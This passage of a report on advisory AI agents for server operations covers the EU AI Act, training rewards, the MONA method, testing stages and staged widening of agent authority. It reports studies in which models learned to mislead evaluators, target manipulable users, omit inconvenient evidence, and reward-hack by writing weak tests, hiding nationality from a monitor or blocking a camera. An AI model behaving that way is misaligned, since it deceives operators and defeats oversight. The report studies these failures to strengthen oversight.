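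The last condition matters because predictions can change events. If an agent forecasts that a server will fail within an hour, the operator may restart it, causing an outage that might not otherwise have happened. Bengio and colleagues propose having the AI forecast what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. A separate check would estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a listed harm, and withhold the answer if the increase was too great.

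LawZero would also train the system to distinguish established facts from what people have said. The training data would present "The web server uses database A" as a statement made by a particular source at a particular time, so the system could doubt it. This distinction is useful for any advisory agent and addresses the kind of error an outdated wiki can cause.

Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. This is the job of a permission classifier. It requires accurate knowledge of the server as well as honest reasoning, because even a perfectly disinterested predictor could approve a bad repair if the evidence it received was wrong.

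*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the proposal would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI, and that the method for building it has practical and theoretical flaws. For example, it questions whether a system could predict the world without being able to model itself. LawZero says that some of its assumptions still need testing. Until they are tested, an operator has no reason to trust a diagnosis more because its source is "non-agentic".

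For terminal agents, the strongest part of Karnofsky's case is that calculating an action can be separated from carrying it out, because a harness can enforce that separation today. Gwern is right that the separation doesn't guarantee safe use and won't last by itself. A team that wants an agent to stay advisory will have to keep defending that choice as the agent improves.

### Responsibility and the EU AI Act

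Companies often assign responsibility to the last person who could have prevented the harm. Meta said its engineer should have made other checks, and Amazon attributed both of its incidents to user error. Yet Amazon changed its controls after the Kiro interruption, which suggests that the engineer's mistake wasn't the only problem.

An operator can fairly be held responsible for a decision only if they had the time, evidence and authority to refuse. Other people are responsible for setting the agent's permissions and keeping the wiki up to date. Before deploying an agent, a team should name who is responsible for each of these. After an incident, it should record what the agent advised and what the operator checked, because otherwise reviewers will see only the final command.

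The EU's AI Act recognises that advice can cause harm even when a person makes the decision. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is harder if operators have lost their diagnostic skills.

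Huang criticises Article 14 for not specifying the level at which oversight must operate. A person might approve 47 commands, each reasonable by itself, without ever seeing their combined outcome. One remedy is to have the operator also approve the intended end state, such as "the database responds normally and no customer records change", and to stop the agent if the results start to diverge from it.

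Most terminal agents will probably fall outside these rules. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI that serves as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which can include cloud services, data centres and the domain name system. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. The Act's introduction cites fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example, and excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. An agent that diagnoses slow pages on a shop's website is therefore unlikely to qualify, but one that helps run a data centre's fire protection could.

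A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. One way to qualify is to perform only a preparatory task for an assessment. An agent that sorts log entries for an engineer might meet that test, but one that recommends a particular repair would have a weaker case because it is meant to influence the decision. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, so an employer who reused terminal recordings for that purpose could bring an otherwise exempt agent under the high-risk rules.

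The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including critical digital infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as machinery and medical devices.

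## Training and testing the agent, and deciding whether to widen its authority

Training reinforces whatever behavior a team rewards, so the team has to decide what counts as good advice. It could reward the agent when the operator accepts a suggestion, when the incident ends, or when experts judge the suggestion sound.

### Three training signals on one fault

In the slow-server example, a sales report began to slow the database at 08:40, the team installed a release at 09:00, and pages became slow at 09:20. The table shows how each reward would score one wrong and one right piece of advice.

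| What earns the reward | "Roll back the 09:00 release" (wrong) | "List the database's longest-running queries" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| The operator accepts the advice | Likely, because it is simple and fits what the operator suspects | Less likely, because it means more work |
| The incident ends | Yes, because the rollback restarts the server and pages load quickly for a while | Yes, but only once the operator finds and cancels the report |
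| Experts judge the advice sound | No, because memory began to rise before the release | Yes |

Rewarding the agent when operators accept its advice teaches it to be persuasive. Operators who see that memory began to rise at 08:45 will accept the rollback less often, so the agent gets more reward by leaving that fact out.

An agent rewarded when an incident is resolved can still earn that reward by steering the operator. It might first suggest closing the incident once pages have loaded normally for ten minutes, and then suggest the rollback, which would pass that test. The operator would then close the incident even though the database was still slow.

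Experts who read the evidence would probably reject the rollback. But their time is expensive, they often disagree, and an agent can learn to persuade them too.

Earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, shows how this happens. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a long text, or ten to check a program. After the model was trained, evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. They approved 48% of wrong programs, up from 30% before training. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. The models were small by today's standards, but an on-call operator has as little time to check as the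 evaluators had.

A model can also learn which users to mislead. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) notes that this happens when the model can see the users' traits. Removing operators' names from training data would therefore help, though the wording of a question may still reveal that an operator is inexperienced.

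### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train an agent without rewarding it for steering. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

Ordinary value of an action = reward now + expected later rewards

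MONA value of an action = reward now + overseer's approval now

The overseer estimates how useful each step will be without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer.

With MONA, the agent's only reward for suggesting that the incident be closed after ten minutes is the score the overseer gives at that moment. It gets no extra credit when the rollback later passes. Even an overseer who misses the trick would have no reason to score this suggestion above a stricter test, so MONA can remove the incentive for a scheme that nobody has noticed.

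Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that bad code passed. The model trained this way had a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

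In another setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from its own rewrite. The researchers had designed the data so that using nationality would improve the score. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's debts as very low relative to income, but warned that an English teacher with identical figures had very little money left over. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never flagged this. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality. A terminal agent trained on outcomes could likewise learn to word an apparently neutral summary to steer the operator towards a particular repair.

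The third setting was a grid game in which the agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected the box going in. The agent with ordinary training learned to block the camera and score twice, while the MONA agent scored once, as intended.

The approval must not depend on what happens next. When the researchers scored each loan summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it, the hidden signals returned, because the summary could influence the copy. An overseer who scored the advice only after seeing whether the operator fixed the server would bring back the same problem.

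MONA does not help when a single step is enough to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, so MONA would not stop an agent from endorsing the operator's wrong theory in one persuasive message. If the overseer can't see the point of an unusual check, MONA also gives the agent little credit for it, even when the check would find the fault. In January 2025, the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring first.

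Telling a model not to cheat is a poor substitute for training or testing it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which the cheating rate was 80% both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate rose to 95% when the prompt asked for only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

The main difficulty with MONA is getting good approval without using too many resources. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the grid game's published data, in which ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none, then replaced the perfect overseer with a small learned model. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original. It had trained for 1,536 steps instead of about a million, and an agent that rarely achieves anything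 has few chances to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether a learned overseer would be safe after full training.

*RLHS* (2025) instead shows raters a simulated outcome before they judge the advice. In three consultancy tasks, this produced more useful advice than training on immediate reactions did, and users remained satisfied. Hindsight should expose the persuasive rollback, because a rater would see the slowdown return. Farquhar and colleagues object that the method also rewards the agent for arranging outcomes that look good.

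Rewarding the agent for naming the confirmed cause is much safer on recorded incidents than during live work, because the agent can't steer an operator whose actions are already recorded. Experts can also score each check the agent proposes before they learn what it would have found, which discourages the agent from guessing the cause without evidence.

### Improvement without retraining

A team can leave the model unchanged and improve the notes and tools in its harness. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, built OpsHarness, which does this automatically around a general agent such as Codex or Claude Code. It works as follows:

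1. After an incident, the operator marks the diagnosis right or wrong and records the actual cause.
2. The agent compares successful and failed investigations and proposes edits, such as a rule that a drop in database sessions is not enough evidence by itself.
3. The software applies the edits to a copy of the harness and reruns the incidents that prompted them. The copy must be at least as accurate, cost at most 5% more, and improve on accuracy or cost.
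4. The copy then diagnoses a separate, varied set of incidents, where it must not lose accuracy or exceed the same cost limit.
5. If it passes both checks, it replaces the live harness. If not, the agent gets up to three rounds to revise the edits.

With OpsHarness, the agents' first choice was fully correct in 59% of cases on average, measured on later incidents from two public datasets. For the same agents, the figure was 36% without OpsHarness and 41% with the harness but no learning. On a cloud provider's own data, which contained 88 confirmed anomalies, accuracy averaged 74% with OpsHarness and 24% without it.

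The check on separate incidents was essential. With it, accuracy averaged 83% after 12 rounds of learning. A version that kept any edit that helped with the original incidents fell to 33%, below the 43% of a version that learned nothing. In one case, that version learned from several network faults to give network anomalies more weight. It then started attributing processor and memory faults to the network, though it had previously diagnosed them correctly.

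These checks can't catch a wrong answer in the feedback. Huang and colleagues describe an engineer who blamed a database and found out 30 minutes later that repairing it hadn't helped. In another incident, OpsHarness began learning within an hour of the alert. If an operator records the wrong cause that quickly, the mistake could become a lasting rule, so the team should confirm the cause before the system learns from the incident. The checks also measure accuracy and cost but not harm, so an edit could improve the average while adding a dangerous suggestion. Because the edits are text, a person can read them before they go live and delete bad ones later, which is much harder with changes to a model's internal weights.

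### A sequence of tests

Automated tests can find some faults in the agent's software before they cause an incident. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that replace the language model with a mock, which returns fixed replies, and automatically check what the rest of the agent does. For an advisory agent, the mock could request `find` with the option `-delete`, and the test would pass only if the harness blocked the command. A team can run such tests after every change, but they don't measure the quality of the real model's advice.

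To test the advice, the team can start by replaying past incidents. The team should give the agent only the information available at the time and hide any later report that names the cause. Replay takes little effort and can't hurt anyone. However, the agent may ask for a measurement that nobody took, which the replay can't supply.

Injecting faults into a test system fills that gap. The team might use up a filesystem's inodes or start a slow database query, then let the agent run any read-only checks. The team knows the true cause because it created the fault. It can also add misleading log entries, or remove the evidence needed for a diagnosis and see whether the agent reports that it can't identify the cause. The method's weakness is that people tend to choose faults they already understand.

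Next, the agent can run silently alongside operators during real incidents. It records its advice without showing it to anyone on call, and reviewers compare that advice with the confirmed cause. This tests the agent on current faults and messy data. Because operators don't see the advice, it can't influence them, but the test also can't show how they would respond to it.

Finally, the team shows the advice in randomly chosen incidents and withholds it in the rest. If operators choose when to use the agent, they may turn to it mainly for hard faults, which would make it seem to slow them down. Google had enough incidents to detect a 10% time saving this way, but most teams don't. If about two-thirds of incidents last between a third and three times the typical length, a team would need roughly 1,400 incidents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% saving. It would need about 33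 per group to detect a 50% saving. A small team may therefore have to rely on the earlier stages for most of its evidence.

### What to measure

| Measure | What to count | Earliest useful stage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cause | Diagnoses that match the confirmed component and fault | Replay |
| Correct next step | Suggested checks that experts consider useful given the evidence at the time | Replay |
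| Harmful suggestions | Advice that would have caused damage, exposed data or destroyed evidence if followed | Replay |
| Abstentions | Cases in which the agent declines to name a cause, split into justified and unjustified | Injected faults |
| Time saved | Difference in time to mitigate with and without advice | Random trial |
| Errors caught | Share of wrong suggestions that operators reject | Drills with injected faults |

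The team should count a harmful suggestion even if the operator ignored it, because another operator might follow it. Real incidents offer few chances to measure how often operators catch the agent's errors, since a good agent is seldom wrong. The team can measure this in drills by planting wrong advice, as long as operators know in advance that some drills will contain it.

Acceptance rate is easy to collect but misleading by itself. Suppose two agents each make 100 suggestions:

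| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 70 of 70 | 75 of 85 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 20 of 30 | 3 of 15 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 78% |

Agent A had the higher acceptance rate, but operators followed its wrong advice 20 times, compared with 3 for agent B. Agent B gave better advice and showed enough evidence for operators to catch most of its mistakes.

Satisfaction surveys have a similar flaw. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave about 400 people one of four versions of the same AI model, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails. One version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement. On a separate factual test in which a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the model without special instructions. Yet people rated this version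 less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. The tasks were not technical, and an operator who later learns the true cause of an incident may come to value an agent that disagreed. A rating collected at the end of the incident, before anyone has confirmed the cause, would miss that change of opinion.

### How Google scores its agents

A replay test needs a record of the right action. Google's software reconstructs incidents from chat messages, notes and typed commands, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe three grades of answer. Automatic rules generate bronze answers, while human experts verify gold ones. Programs also generate silver answers, but Google uses the gold answers to estimate how reliable each silver answer is. Experts regularly review a varied sample of incidents to produce more gold answers.

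The grades matter because errors in the answers distort the agent's score. Suppose an agent matches the bronze answer in 950 of 1,000 incidents, but a sample review finds that 10% of those matching answers were wrong. Then only about 855 of the matches were correct.

Every night, Google tests its agents on recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, including the reasoning and the choice of tools. Ordinary code grades the final repair, which must match the reference answer's exact parameters. An answer of "roll back" earns no credit unless it names the right program and version. This strictness is appropriate for an agent that may later run the command, because the agent could diagnose the problem correctly and still roll back the wrong program. But the code can mark a good repair wrong because the engineers on duty chose a different one, so experts should review a sample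 of the mismatches.

Google collects much of its gold data when an engineer declares an incident mitigated. The software suggests which repairs the engineer made, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects each suggestion. This saves work, but a tired engineer may accept a wrong suggestion, just as people approve dangerous commands. A team that copies the method should occasionally ask a second engineer to list the repairs without seeing the suggestions.

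### How many clean cases are enough

Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that Google's agents gain autonomy only after sustained, statistically significant success on gold data, but they give no threshold. A simple rule shows how much evidence a clean record provides. If the true rate of harmful suggestions is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

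(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Cases with no harmful suggestion | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Time needed at 10 incidents a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 3 months |
| 300 | 1% | 2.5 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 25 years |

One harmful suggestion in 300 cases raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and the team would then need about 470 cases in total to bring the bound back to 1%. The team shouldn't drop the failure from the record just because somebody has fixed the error.

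Whether 1% is good enough depends on the cost of a mistake. In the earlier example, a wrong repair cost $200,000 and waiting for approval cost $2,000. At a 1% error rate, mistakes cost an average of $2,000 per repair, so a reviewer who caught every mistake would save only as much as the waiting cost. That would be an argument for letting the agent act alone, provided the team could survive an occasional $200,000 loss.

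The rule holds only if future cases resemble the tested ones. If 290 of the 300 cases were full disks and 10 were damaged databases, the clean record is weak evidence about databases, because the upper bound for those 10 cases alone is about 26%. Rare faults are often the ones that can do the most damage, so the team should calculate a bound for each type of fault.

Cases also have to be independent. If one bug fills the same disk 30 times and the agent solves it each time, those incidents should count as little more than one case. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which 36% of incidents with written repair guides occurred at least twice, so repetition is a practical concern.

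A clean record also becomes weaker evidence when the system changes, such as after a move to a new database. If the agent gets a new model or edits its own harness, it is partly a new agent, and the team should repeat the replay and fault-injection tests before relying on the old record. Injected faults can supply hundreds of cases quickly, but a bound based on them applies only to faults like those the team injected.

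### Widening authority and taking it back

Because the evidence differs by fault and repair, a team should widen the agent's authority for one type of action at a time. An agent with a good record on slow database queries might first gain permission to cancel read-only reports with approval, and later without it. That record would not justify letting it roll back releases. The team can permanently withhold permission for some actions, such as deleting customer data, because no clean record would be long enough to justify granting it.

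An agent that gives good advice may still write unsafe commands. Before an advisory agent becomes an ask-first agent, the team should have it write the exact command in silent mode and compare the target and every option with those an expert would have used. Once the agent is asking for approval, the team should count each request that an operator rightly refuses as a failure, even though no damage occurred, because otherwise the operator's vigilance would make the agent look safer than it is.

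Google also widens its agents' authority in stages, which it calls progressive authorization. Its first targets for repair without approval are routine problems, such as local capacity shortages and known types of temporary task failure. After a repair, its AI Operator waits for a set time to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't. An alert can clear for the wrong reason, so a team should also have experts review a random sample of the repairs made without approval.

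Google also lets an agent act alone only under certain conditions. Its control program sends a request to an engineer for approval when the risk is too high or the production system looks abnormal. This works only if somebody is available, so an unanswered request should expire without running, and the system should call the next person on duty.

A team could require human approval again for a type of action after the agent causes harm with it, or after a new model or major system change, until the agent has built up a new track record. Setting these triggers in advance is safer than debating them after an incident, when the people who championed the agent may be reluctant to restrict it.

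Google's "Red Button" is an emergency control that can pause all the company's agents, block new actions or withdraw every agent's permission to act without approval. But pausing an agent halfway through restarting a group of servers may leave too few running to handle the traffic. For each type of action, the team should decide in advance whether a stopped agent should freeze, finish the current step or undo it. The team should also practise using the button on a test system, including while the network is failing, when operators are most likely to need it.
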